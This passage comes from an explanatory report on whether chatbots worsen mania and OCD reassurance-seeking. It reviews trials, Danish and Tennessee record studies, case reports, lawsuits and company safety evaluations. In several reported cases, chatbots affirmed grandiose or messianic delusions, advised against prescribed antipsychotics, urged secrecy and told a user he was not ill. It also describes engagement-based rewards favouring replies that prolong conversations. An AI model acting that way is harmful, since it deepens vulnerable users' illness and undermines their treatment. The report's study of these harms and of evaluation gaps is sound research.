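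Real moods don't follow such a simple rule, but the calculation shows how a chatbot could leave nearly all its users unaffected and still make an episode considerably worse for a few. A company that looked only at average wellbeing could easily miss this.

### What would break it

Weakening any link would slow the loop, and sleep seems the best place to start. *Vulnerability to bipolar disorder is linked to sleep and sleepiness* cites a trial in which cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, given between episodes, reduced relapses into mania or hypomania. In the chart review *Increased sleep duration precedes the improvement of other symptom domains*, patients treated for acute mania slept longer before their other symptoms improved. This might be because sleep drives recovery, but many drugs for mania are sedating, so sleep might increase first anyway.

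Timing probably matters too. Park reports that keeping patients in darkness at night sped up recovery from acute mania only when treatment began within two weeks of onset. This fits the idea that an episode eventually sustains itself. If timing matters in the same way for a chatbot's replies, a reply that helps someone go to bed could be valuable in the first few days and make little difference later. But the first few days are also when the person's messages are most likely to look normal.

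A calmer tone, or fewer questions at the end of replies, would affect the user's mood and talkativeness rather than their sleep. The evidence for those links is weaker, so it is harder to predict how much these changes would help. Arguing with the user could backfire. Johnson and Weinberg found that general social support did not predict the course of mania, but family conflict and parental criticism predicted worse manic symptoms in several studies, mostly of adolescents. They suggest that conflict is agitating. A lecture from a chatbot might also agitate a user, though these findings are about families.

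### The case that the chatbot adds nothing

The rival explanation is that the episode causes the chatbot use and isn't affected by it. Mania kept people awake long before chatbots existed. Without a chatbot, the woman might have filled notebooks with her business plan or phoned everyone she knew, and she would have been just as ill.

The reported cases don't rule this out. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* notes that, without systematic research, nobody knows what most of the people in them were suffering from. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) describe a patient who became psychotic after months of heavy late-night chatbot use, and accept that such use may be an early sign of illness rather than a cause.

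Heavy chatbot use before an episode would not prove that the chatbot helped cause it. The wearable studies found that sleep can change a few days before hypomania is apparent. A person might well use a chatbot at four in the morning then because she is already awake, and the log would show heavy use before the episode even if the chatbot had done nothing to bring it on.

Chatbot use could also be beneficial overall if it replaces activities that are more exciting or more dangerous. A manic person who spends the night typing to a chatbot might otherwise have spent it in a casino or ringing her employer.

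The disagreement is largely about whether a chatbot keeps people with mania awake longer than the mania alone would. If the woman would have been awake until five anyway, she loses no sleep by talking to it. But if she would have become bored at one and slept for three more hours, the sleep-deprivation experiments give good reason to think the conversation could make her worse. Given how many people use chatbots at night, this probably happens sometimes, but it could be uncommon, and the average effect on people with mania could be close to zero.

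The release tests described earlier could reward a version of the chatbot for prolonging her episode, but only if its conversations with her feed the illness.

### Reassurance-seeking in obsessive-compulsive disorder

Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) compulsively seek reassurance to relieve intrusive fears, called obsessions. Someone who fears they infected a stranger, for example, may feel better when told this is very unlikely, until they think of a detail they left out of their question and the doubt returns.

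Psychologists explain repeated requests for reassurance by negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes stronger because it ends something unpleasant. Each answer relieves the person's anxiety, which teaches them that asking works. They never find out whether the anxiety would have faded without an answer, and over time the urge to ask grows stronger.

A chatbot suits this pattern unusually well because, as *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* notes, it will answer the same question as often as someone asks. A husband who hears the question for the tenth time gets impatient, and a therapist may decline to answer. People with body dysmorphic disorder, who are preoccupied with flaws they see in their appearance, can upload photographs and ask the chatbot how they look. People who hoard can keep getting more things to check before they throw something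 away. The framework predicts less effect on hair-pulling and skin-picking, where the relief comes mostly from the act itself.

Shame may also lead people to ask a machine. The International OCD Foundation's *Digital Reassurance Seeking in OCD* (2026) gives the example of someone finding new ways to ask ChatGPT whether they might have spread a virus. It cites a 2025 study by Parsons and colleagues suggesting that people turn to others for emotional support, and to the internet when they feel ashamed or fear judgement. People with OCD reported shame more often. Friends and relatives may therefore not know about the conversations most likely to become compulsive.

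Research on the subject is recent and limited. *Reassurance Robots* (2026), which looks at OCD and generative AI, reports that a July 2025 search of a major computing library found only nine publications with the disorder in their titles. The podcast Code & Cure discusses Golden and Aboujaoude's 2026 model of how general-purpose chatbots can perpetuate OCD and anxiety disorders. Its hosts use a question about germs to show how the same chatbot can give useful advice and then enable the compulsion. None of this work measures whether patients who use chatbots fare worse than those who do not.

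The closest patient data come from people seeking psychotherapy at a German university clinic. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that those with anxiety disorders used chatbots more than other patients did, even after adjustment for age and sex. They were also more likely to say that a chatbot had helped them in a personal crisis, though the researchers warn that such reports are not a clear sign of therapeutic value. The researchers give reassurance-seeking as one possible reason for the heavier use. Reassurance-seeking also occurs in OCD, which is a separate diagnosis from the anxiety disorders.

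Training on approval could reward reassurance because the relief is immediate, even if it doesn't last. A user who has just been told that she almost certainly infected nobody may honestly give the answer a thumbs-up, even if she dislikes the conversation as a whole and regrets it the next day. A reply that explains why more reassurance would not help leaves her anxious, and would probably get a lower rating. Training on engagement could also reward reassurance. If the relief wore off after eight minutes and she wrote again, her message would fall within the ten-minute window of Meta's p(continue) model and count in the reply's favour.

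As in mania, the chatbot does not have to say anything false. The stranger very probably was not infected, and the tenth answer is as accurate as the first. But a person can seek reassurance many times in an hour, and the pattern is visible within a single conversation. The proposed loop in mania depends on sleep, so it takes days and may be hard to see in any one exchange. Many people with OCD also know that their fears are excessive, and could ask a chatbot in advance to stop reassuring them. A person is less likely to want such a limit during a manic episode.

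### Stimulants and behavioural addiction

Stimulant drugs can produce much the same pattern of use, because they keep people awake, active and talkative. They can also trigger mania. Park cites a study of adults with bipolar disorder in which methylphenidate, a common drug for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, was associated with 6.7 times the risk of mania in the first three months when patients took it without a mood stabiliser. Someone who takes a stimulant to finish a project overnight may well use a chatbot for the same project. If mania follows, people could blame the chatbot for something the drug caused.

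Other researchers describe heavy chatbot use as a behavioural addiction, like compulsive gambling. Treuer and Incze argue that chatbots are rewarding because they are always available and give instant personal feedback, which can lead people to use them more and sleep less. Many studies covered by the scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* take a similar view and look for signs such as tolerance and withdrawal, although addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis.

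Addiction and mania could produce the same pattern of chatbot use in one week's log, but the patterns should differ over several months. Chatbot use driven by mania should drop back when the episode ends, whereas addictive use should continue even when the person's mood is stable. Some people may have both, if a habit that began during an episode outlasts it.

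## Clinical and usage evidence on chatbots and mania

No published study seems to have compared how much the same people write to a chatbot when they are manic and when they are well. Studies of large numbers of users have not measured mania, and the few manic patients studied were not assessed for how much they used chatbots when well. The study with the strongest design is a randomised trial, but it is the least relevant to mania.

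### A randomised trial of light use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 adults used ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for about five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

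Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much time to spend, and someone who was becoming lonely or unwell may have chosen more. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* therefore calls the link between long daily use and worse outcomes a correlation. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT helped or harmed people overall.

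The randomised part is more informative about how design affects use. People assigned to text averaged 4.35 minutes a day, those assigned to the neutral voice 5.56 and those assigned to the engaging voice 6.16. Speaking may take longer than typing, so it is fairer to compare the two voices, and people with the engaging voice spent 11% more time than those with the neutral one. Only 981 of 2,539 recruits finished, which weakens even this result a little. The wellbeing comparisons are weaker still, because Fang and colleagues found less loneliness and dependence with voice than with text only after adjusting for time spent, which was itself affected by the use of voice.

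The trial did not measure mania. Its heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, so the trial cannot show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for most of the night.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT

The companion study covers much heavier use but was not randomized. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, affection and dependence. They compared ordinary users of ChatGPT's voice mode with heavy users, those who ranked in the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day.

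Phang and colleagues examined roughly 6,000 heavy users in detail, and most of them rarely showed any given sign. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most users' conversations stayed about as emotional or became less so, but a small group's became more emotional. The researchers say they could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in those users' lives caused the increase.

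A manic episode is one possible cause. The rule for selecting heavy users would suit a study of mania quite well, since a single day of extraordinarily heavy use was enough to enter the group and the researchers then kept following the person. But they had no clinical information about these users, and none of the 25 classifiers covered mania.

### OpenAI's estimate of psychosis and mania

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be 560,000 people.

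The second percentage counts only messages that themselves show signs of illness, so the two percentages don't imply that these users write only a seventh as much as everyone else. A person who sends 500 messages about a business plan and three about a divine mission may add only three to that count.

Suppose the average user sends *N* messages a week, and a share *f* of an affected user's messages show signs. There are 0.0001*N* such messages per user overall, and they all come from 0.0007 of the users, so each affected user sends *N*/7 of them. The affected user's total is then

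T = N / (7f)

These users write as much as the average user if one in seven of their messages shows signs of mania or psychosis, and ten times as much if one in seventy does. OpenAI did not report this fraction (*f*), so its estimate is compatible with either. The estimate also combines mania with psychosis, and psychosis does not necessarily make people talk more.

A large user base would include many ill people even if the chatbot had no effect on them, so the estimate does not show that chatbots are making people ill. About 0.5% of people have bipolar disorder, and the patients in BipoSense were manic or hypomanic on about 3% of days. Those figures would put about 0.015% of people in an episode on any given day, before counting anyone with another form of psychosis.

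The estimate could also be too high or too low. OpenAI acknowledges some false positives, which inflate the estimate more when a condition is this rare, and its system could easily miss a manic person whose messages are ambitious but coherent.

### Patient records in Denmark

Health records are useful because clinicians have assessed the patients. Østergaard's group, in a 2026 study in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*, searched the records of all 53,974 people who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty likely misspellings in more than ten million notes. Only 181 notes, covering 126 patients, contained one of these terms.

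Two of the researchers read the notes and agreed that those of 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. The main problem was delusions for 11 of these patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. It was mania, hypomania or a mixed state for fewer than five, and obsessions or compulsions for fewer than five; the researchers withheld the exact numbers to protect patients' identities. They assigned each patient only one main problem, so someone with grandiose delusions during a manic episode could be among the 11.

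Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's estimate for weekly users only by coincidence. The Danish figure is not a rate of harm among chatbot users, because nobody knows how many of the patients used a chatbot. Staff did not routinely ask, and the search would have missed notes that mentioned only another company's product. Dividing 38 by the 126 patients doesn't give that rate either, because clinicians are more likely to record chatbot use when it seems to matter.

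Another reason the records cannot establish a cause is that a note may record that a manic patient spent the night writing to ChatGPT, but not what the patient would have done without it. The researchers looked for notes *compatible* with harm, which is a much lower standard than evidence of harm. They also found 32 patients who appeared to use chatbots constructively, such as to understand their symptoms or for company, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

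Press accounts made the study sound much stronger than it was. In the *Fortune* article *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal*, Gioino (2026) wrote of "a very high percentage of case studies" in which chatbots reinforced delusions and manic episodes. For mania, it was at most four (3%) of the 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots. Gioino also wrote that the study found an increase in suicidal thoughts and self-harm, but the study counted notes and did not measure whether either had increased in the patients.

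The same article compared the 32 constructive cases with all 54,000 patients, but the natural comparison is with the 38 harmful cases, because both numbers come from the same small set of notes. It also described the 32 as cases in which chatbots had relieved loneliness, though companionship was only one of several constructive uses. Digital Watch's *Study warns AI chatbots can reinforce delusions and mania* says the researchers found that chatbots can worsen these conditions, but the researchers wrote that the notes are not evidence of a causal effect.

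Aarhus University's press release, *New research*, includes that caution and also quotes Østergaard as saying that the cases are only the tip of the iceberg. He may well be right that many harmful cases went unrecorded, but a great deal of harmless use went unrecorded too.

### Patient records in Tennessee

A second study of patient records is more informative about bipolar disorder, though only about its psychotic forms. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and identified 28 whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. Seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features. The method excluded anyone with hypomania, or with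 mania but no psychosis.

The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and had set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. In six others, AI had become the subject of the delusion. Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 patients (18%) whose chatbot use appeared neutral. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be more vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. But clinicians also tend to take a fuller history from new patients, so they would be more likely to ask them about chatbots.

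Twenty-four of the cases (86%) dated from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, a period that made up about 57% of the study. GPT-4o's sycophancy might partly explain why so many cases came after its release, but by then many more people were using chatbots and clinicians had begun to hear about the problem, which could also have raised the number.

Bergson and colleagues report a prevalence of 0.013%, which is the share of patients with a recorded case over more than three years. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness in a single week, whether or not the chatbot had made them worse. Bergson and colleagues say that their figure agrees with OpenAI's, but the agreement means little because the two measures are so different.

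### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Neither record study shows how the conversations developed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people, many from a support group, who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message using 28 categories, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

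The chatbot attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of its messages, resembling the encouragement that Østergaard worries about in mania. Moore and colleagues estimated how many messages remained in a conversation after each kind of message, adjusting for how far the conversation had already gone. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. It also tended to be longer after claims that the user or the user's ideas were of great importance.

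This could be because such replies keep people talking, or equally because an excited user both draws grand statements from the chatbot and carries on for hours. Either way, a reward model trained on these logs to predict whether the user will continue would probably score such replies highly.

The logs are weaker evidence about mania itself. All 19 people had reported harm and showed signs of delusions, so the study cannot show how often conversations turn out this way. None of the 28 categories covers elated mood, racing thoughts or lost sleep. Some participants may have been manic, but the researchers did not diagnose them.

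### Four patients

Case reports provide the diagnoses and order of events that the larger studies lack. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a Danish student whom Munkholm treated. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports on a London man who became manic after taking several drugs. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who was later diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe an American medical professional they treated, who had either a brief psychotic disorder or mania with psychosis.

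| Patient | Chatbot use | Sleep | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish student, twenties | Uploaded about 200 pages of his diary three months before admission; eight weeks of intense use | No reduced need for sleep | Thesis, illness in the family, foot injury |
| London man, thirties | Long conversations during the week after taking drugs | About 5 hours in six nights | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol; debt and work stress |
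| Girl of 13 | Thousands of messages over three months; sessions of 5 hours at night | None in the final week | Family history of mood disorder, probable viral illness, energy drinks, school pressure |
| American woman, 26 | Overnight conversation shortly before admission | Very little for at least two nights | Stimulant medication, antidepressant, history of depression |

Chatbot use is least likely to have started the episode in the London man's case. He took a large dose of psilocybin along with the other drugs, and the chatbot conversation he gave his doctors began afterwards. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause. Psilocybin is a plausible cause, though the evidence on psychedelics and mania is mixed. *Psychedelic-induced hypomania and mania* cites a survey in which about a third of 541 people with self-reported bipolar disorder had new or worse symptoms in the week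 after taking psilocybin, but these included anxiety and poor sleep as well as mania.

ChatGPT may still have made his illness harder to treat. It told him that people with mania usually lack insight and that asking about it was a sign of strength. It also advised against olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused the drug in the emergency department. Some of ChatGPT's advice was sensible and, judged alone, would have passed a safety test. It told him to get enough sleep, not to quit his job without a plan and not to publish a two-hour recording of his thoughts.

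The American woman's two episodes allow a rough comparison within one person. She first used GPT-4o after a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, and spent another sleepless night asking it about her dead brother. It warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her she was not crazy. According to Live Science, Pierre said she had not believed she could communicate with her brother before that night. Three months later, after restarting her stimulant, stopping her antipsychotic and sleeping little while travelling, she became delusional again. She was then using GPT-5, which she found harder to manipulate, and Pierre and colleagues say her delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Lost sleep and stimulants may therefore have been enough to cause the second episode, and perhaps the first.

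The girl's history fits the proposed loop of late conversations, lost sleep and mania better. She began messaging the chatbot three months before she reached hospital, and she recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to what she called a "replacement friend". The chatbot told her that a boy returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a family history of mood disorder, and had a depressive episode about two months after the mania. Aquilina treats the chatbot as one of several risks. Without it, the mania might have come later, been less severe, or been just the same.

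The Danish student had the fewest other risk factors, with no psychiatric history, no relatives with mental illness and no drug use. He came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed this and urged him to keep his ideas from people who did not understand him. He kept using it in hospital, where it continued to confirm his delusions.

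Munkholm and Østergaard agree with the patient that the episode would not have happened without ChatGPT. A single case cannot establish that, which they partly acknowledge by saying that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. People also have first manic episodes without using chatbots, and giving a chatbot 200 pages of a diary might have been an early symptom.

His diagnosis also makes the case harder to interpret. He was more active and talkative than usual, but he slept normally and his mood was not clearly elevated. The doctors settled on mania only months after his discharge, when the chat log showed how grandiose he had been. That log is both evidence of his symptoms and a record of the chatbot encouraging them. If the diagnosis is right, the case also suggests that a chatbot could contribute to mania without first depriving someone of sleep.

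None of these reports compares the patient's message count with a count from when the patient was well. They show that people can use a chatbot heavily around the time of a manic episode, but not how much the episode increased their use. Doctors are also more likely to publish a case in which a chatbot played a striking part than one in which a manic patient used it uneventfully or lost interest.

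Reviews can make this literature look larger than it is. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) refers to 35 clinical cases, but these are publications, including opinion articles, a survey of students and the Danish record study. One publication describes a 30-year-old autistic man with mania who needed three hospital stays after using ChatGPT. He closely resembles a man whose lawsuit against OpenAI was already widely reported, so the same person may appear twice in the evidence.

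### Lawsuits and clinicians' impressions

That lawsuit, brought by Jacob Irwin, contains the most specific figure for how much a person diagnosed with mania wrote to a chatbot. According to Good Morning America, it alleges an average of 730 messages a day, or one every two minutes around the clock. If that includes ChatGPT's replies, Irwin sent about half of them. His lawyers had reason to choose the most striking figure. Showing any effect of mania would also require comparing it with his use when he was well.

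TweakTown's *ChatGPT admits it drove an autistic person to mania* reports that Irwin told the chatbot he was hardly sleeping or eating and asked whether he was ill. The chatbot said he was not, by any clinical standard. Doctors later diagnosed a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms. If the quotations are accurate, Irwin had told the chatbot about two warning signs.

Brinsa's blog post *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow* describes another lawsuit, in which Michael Lines alleges that he told ChatGPT he had bipolar disorder, named his medication and said he feared he was having a delusion. GPT-4o allegedly treated his manic episode as a spiritual calling and affirmed that he was Jesus. Brinsa's blog is a weak source, and both complaints present one side of a dispute. But the allegation matters for chatbot design because, if it is true, Lines supplied the diagnosis that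 a company normally lacks.

Clinicians' impressions are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health) summarises a January 2026 *New York Times* report for which more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their mostly negative experiences. In a survey by the Society of Digital Psychiatry, about a third of respondents said they had treated someone whose beliefs or symptoms a chatbot had influenced. Clinicians who had seen such a case were probably more inclined to reply. Nobody appears to have published a survey asking people with bipolar disorder how their chatbot use changes during an episode, which would be a fairly cheap way to start.

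### How to separate cause from effect

*The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review, concludes that existing evidence cannot establish whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The same is true of mania. In an article from the University of California, San Francisco, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma describes three possibilities: heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of the illness, may trigger it in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or may worsen an illness that would have developed anyway. He compares the first to a patient of his who takes many showers when becoming manic, where the showers are a symptom of the mania and not its cause.

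More than one of these can be true of the same person. A simple model allows for influence in both directions:

illness tomorrow = a × (illness today) + b × (use today)

use tomorrow = c × (use today) + d × (illness today)

The loop described in the previous section requires both that illness increases chatbot use (*d* > 0) and that this use worsens the illness (*b* > 0).

To estimate *d*, researchers would need to make the within-person comparison described earlier, using a year or more of chat logs, sleep data and symptom ratings. UCSF and Stanford University have announced a study that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. Daily questionnaires could fill the gaps between clinical interviews. In *Ecological Assessment of Transdiagnostic Clinical Symptoms in Serious Mental Illness*, answers about elevated mood rose and fell with the same person's mania ratings but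 did not distinguish one person from another.

Estimating *b* is harder because an unrecognised episode may already be keeping the person awake and writing. More detailed logs would help establish the timing but could not rule this out.

Random assignment could test whether one version of a chatbot leads to more manic episodes than another, and companies already use it in their A/B tests. If users agreed to let researchers link their assigned version to their health records, and the test ran for months instead of a week, a difference in manic episodes between the groups would be evidence that one version had caused or prevented some of them. The test would show which version was worse, but not whether either was worse than no chatbot.

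A smaller trial could recruit people with bipolar disorder while they are well and randomly assign half of them a chatbot that winds conversations down late at night. In the Japanese study of bedroom light, 23% of patients had a manic or hypomanic episode within two years. At that rate, a trial would need roughly 165 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% reduction in risk, and about 1,200 in each to detect a 20% reduction.

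Measuring sleep could give an earlier answer, because every participant would provide sleep data but few people become manic in any one month. If people given the night-time limit wrote less but slept no longer, the chatbot was probably not keeping them awake. If they slept longer and had fewer episodes, late-night use had been contributing to the illness, even if the illness had also been causing the use.

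## Recognising mania in a conversation and teaching a different response

A company can change how its chatbot responds to manic users before anyone knows whether chatbots make mania worse. The most direct way is to leave the general reward in place and add training for conversations that show signs of the illness. In the simplest version, developers would train the chatbot to maximise

r(x, y) + w · p(x) · s(x, y)

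Here r(x, y) is the general reward for reply *y* in conversation *x*, p(x) is the estimated probability that the user is manic, s(x, y) is a score for how well the reply suits a manic person, and *w* is the weight on that score.

Suppose the general reward is 0.15 higher for "tell me more" than for "it is late, sleep first", and *s* is 1 for the advice to sleep and 0 for the other reply. The advice scores higher overall only if w · p(x) is above 0.15. With *w* set to 1, the chatbot suggests sleep when the user is more than 15% likely to be manic, and otherwise asks for more. Manic users whose illness goes unnoticed still get the reply with the higher general reward. Real training is more complicated, but any target added for mania also depends on recognising it.

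### OpenAI's October 2025 update

The best-documented attempt is the update that OpenAI made in October 2025 to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The company describes a process of five steps:

1. Staff define the problem in detailed guides, called taxonomies, which set out the features of sensitive conversations and describe ideal and undesired replies. The mental-health taxonomy covers psychosis and mania, along with milder signs such as an isolated delusion.
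2. They look for these problems in real conversations and build tests from difficult ones.
3. Outside clinicians review the definitions.
4. The company trains the model further and changes the product, for example by sending sensitive conversations that began with another model to a safer one.
5. Staff measure the results and start again where they fall short.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part. Some wrote ideal replies to mental-health prompts, and others rated or analysed the replies of different models. OpenAI reported these results for conversations about severe mental health symptoms:

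| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | August version of GPT-5 | Compliance rose from 27% to 92% |
| Estimate from difficult conversations in ordinary use | August version of GPT-5 | 65% fewer non-compliant replies |
| Ratings by clinicians (sample of 677) | GPT-4o | 39% fewer undesired replies |

On the automated test, the non-compliant share fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 90%. The clinicians found only about 39% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. Part of the difference may come from the choice of comparison model, and from OpenAI building the automated test around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI also used its taxonomies to teach the model and to define compliance, so the model had in effect been trained for the test. The clinicians' figure is probably the safer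 guide, although they came from the same network that had helped with the training.

The clinicians agreed with each other on 71–77% of judgements. How good that is depends on how often they marked a reply as undesirable. If each did so half the time, they would agree on 50% by chance, and 74%, the middle of the range, would be about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If each did so a fifth of the time, they would agree on 68% by chance, and 74% would be only slightly better.

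Experts disagree partly about principle. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, worked with psychologists and psychiatrists on seven criteria for replies to people with psychosis. They count challenging a delusion as a fault, because the user may look for evidence to defend it. Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, instead give their best score to replies that push back or ground the user in reality.

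OpenAI's sample reply would do badly on the first standard but well on the second. In it, the chatbot tells a frightened user that no aircraft can steal his thoughts, lists grounding exercises and suggests people he could contact. It then says "Let's keep talking" and asks what frightens him most. That may be kind to someone who is terrified, but it would encourage an elated person to keep talking through the night. OpenAI published one sample about delusions and one about emotional reliance, but none about elation.

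### What the scores miss

A good overall score doesn't show that the model handles mania well. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the exact scores as 0.273 and 0.926 and defines the test as covering isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. If 100 of 1,000 test conversations concerned mania, the model could fail 74 of them and still score 92.6% by passing all the others.

Slow change is harder to test. The Danish student whom Østergaard and Munkholm describe first used ChatGPT for his master's thesis, then for advice on self-development, and gradually for deeply personal matters. His mania developed over eight weeks. A test that opens with a grandiose claim starts near the end of a history like this, and a grader who saw only the first month might find nothing wrong with any reply.

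Graders can miss the harm even in a full transcript if they judge it one reply at a time. Forty answers may each be sound and comply with policy, yet together keep the user up until 5 a.m. To notice this, a grader would need the time of each message and a rule that counts lost sleep as a bad outcome. OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in long conversations, but that test concerned suicide and self-harm.

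### Mental-health scores in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), a system card reporting the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a test in which a simulated user's messages change in response to the chatbot's replies. The score is the share of the chatbot's messages that comply with policy. For mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.981 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna 0.977, both below the 0.991 of the model they replaced.

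OpenAI considers Sol and its predecessor comparable on this test and saw no increase in undesirable mental-health replies when it tried the new model on users. Still, the risk of a violation adds up when somebody writes all night. At 0.981 per message, a conversation with fifty replies would have a 62% chance of containing at least one violation if errors were independent, against 36% at 0.991. The real figures should be lower, because errors probably cluster in a few conversations and OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases.

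In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of test. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna did not differ significantly from their predecessors.

The company has also started to address risks that build up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates in May to help ChatGPT notice subtle or changing cues. The Astra card describes a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. Detecting mania would require this kind of information, but OpenAI describes testing the safeguard on self-harm and violence.

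Anthropic's June 2026 system card lists mental-health tests for suicide and self-harm and for disordered eating, but none for mania. In September, Anthropic reported results for Claude Mythos 5.1 on a broader set of safety tests that includes user wellbeing. The model handled long conversations about as well as its predecessor but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did.

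Anthropic tests whether a model can change course by having it continue real conversations that have already become worrying. This method would suit mania well. A company could use the last night of a three-week run of messages, with timestamps.

### Independent tests that include mania

The independent test most relevant to mania is *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), in which simulated users try to draw bad replies from a chatbot. One manic user presents sleeplessness and risk-taking as signs of genius. Another questions the need for sleep, medication or monitoring, and a third is excited about a large bet or working without sleep. A fourth, whose friends or clinicians suspect mania, calls it passion or ambition. None of these scenarios requires the user to be delusional, so the audit covers harms that a test of false beliefs would miss.

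*AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (GMJ News, 2026), which appears to cover the same audit, reports that chatbots frequently amplified users' vulnerabilities across 810 conversations. That finding covers several conditions, so it doesn't show how well chatbots respond to mania in particular. The simulated users also press for a bad reply, whereas an actual user might only ask for help with a pitch, and the chatbot would have to notice the problem unprompted.

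*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) includes a subtler simulated user. The researchers told a language model to play someone at "the beginnings of mania", not to overdo it, and to let the conversation affect the character's mood. They could then see whether a chatbot's replies would raise the character's mood further. But that mood reflects only a language model's idea of how mania develops, and nobody has checked such simulations against the messages of real patients in the first week of illness.

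Reese and colleagues describe two earlier tests that included mania. Grabb and colleagues wrote 16 prompts about psychiatric emergencies, and psychiatrists labelled the replies safe, borderline or unsafe. Before the study on chat logs, Moore and colleagues tested five kinds of symptom, including mania and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Both teams wrote separate criteria for each prompt, which makes the judgements clearer but means someone has to write new criteria for every new situation.

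Tests of how chatbots respond to delusions give some indirect evidence about the grandiose side of mania. Au Yeung and colleagues ran 16 scripted conversations, each twelve turns long, with eight models available in 2025. On a scale from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (amplifies it), replies averaged 1.13 for grandiose or messianic themes, 0.74 for romantic ones and 0.66 for delusions of hidden messages. The models did significantly worse when the user hid the delusion in ordinary-sounding requests than when the user stated it outright. Manic requests may often sound ordinary too, such as asking for help with a letter to the bank. All eight models are now old, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores.

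The largest simulation, *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), does not include mania. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues ran 2,160 scenarios about addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide through four models, and judged that 37% of the graded replies made matters worse. They argue that tests of isolated replies cannot capture harm that accumulates. But their grader, a language model, saw a summary of the scenario and not the earlier conversation, so although it could recognise a bad reply, it could not tell when a series of acceptable replies had gone on too long.

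### Sixty-three true cases and a thousand false ones

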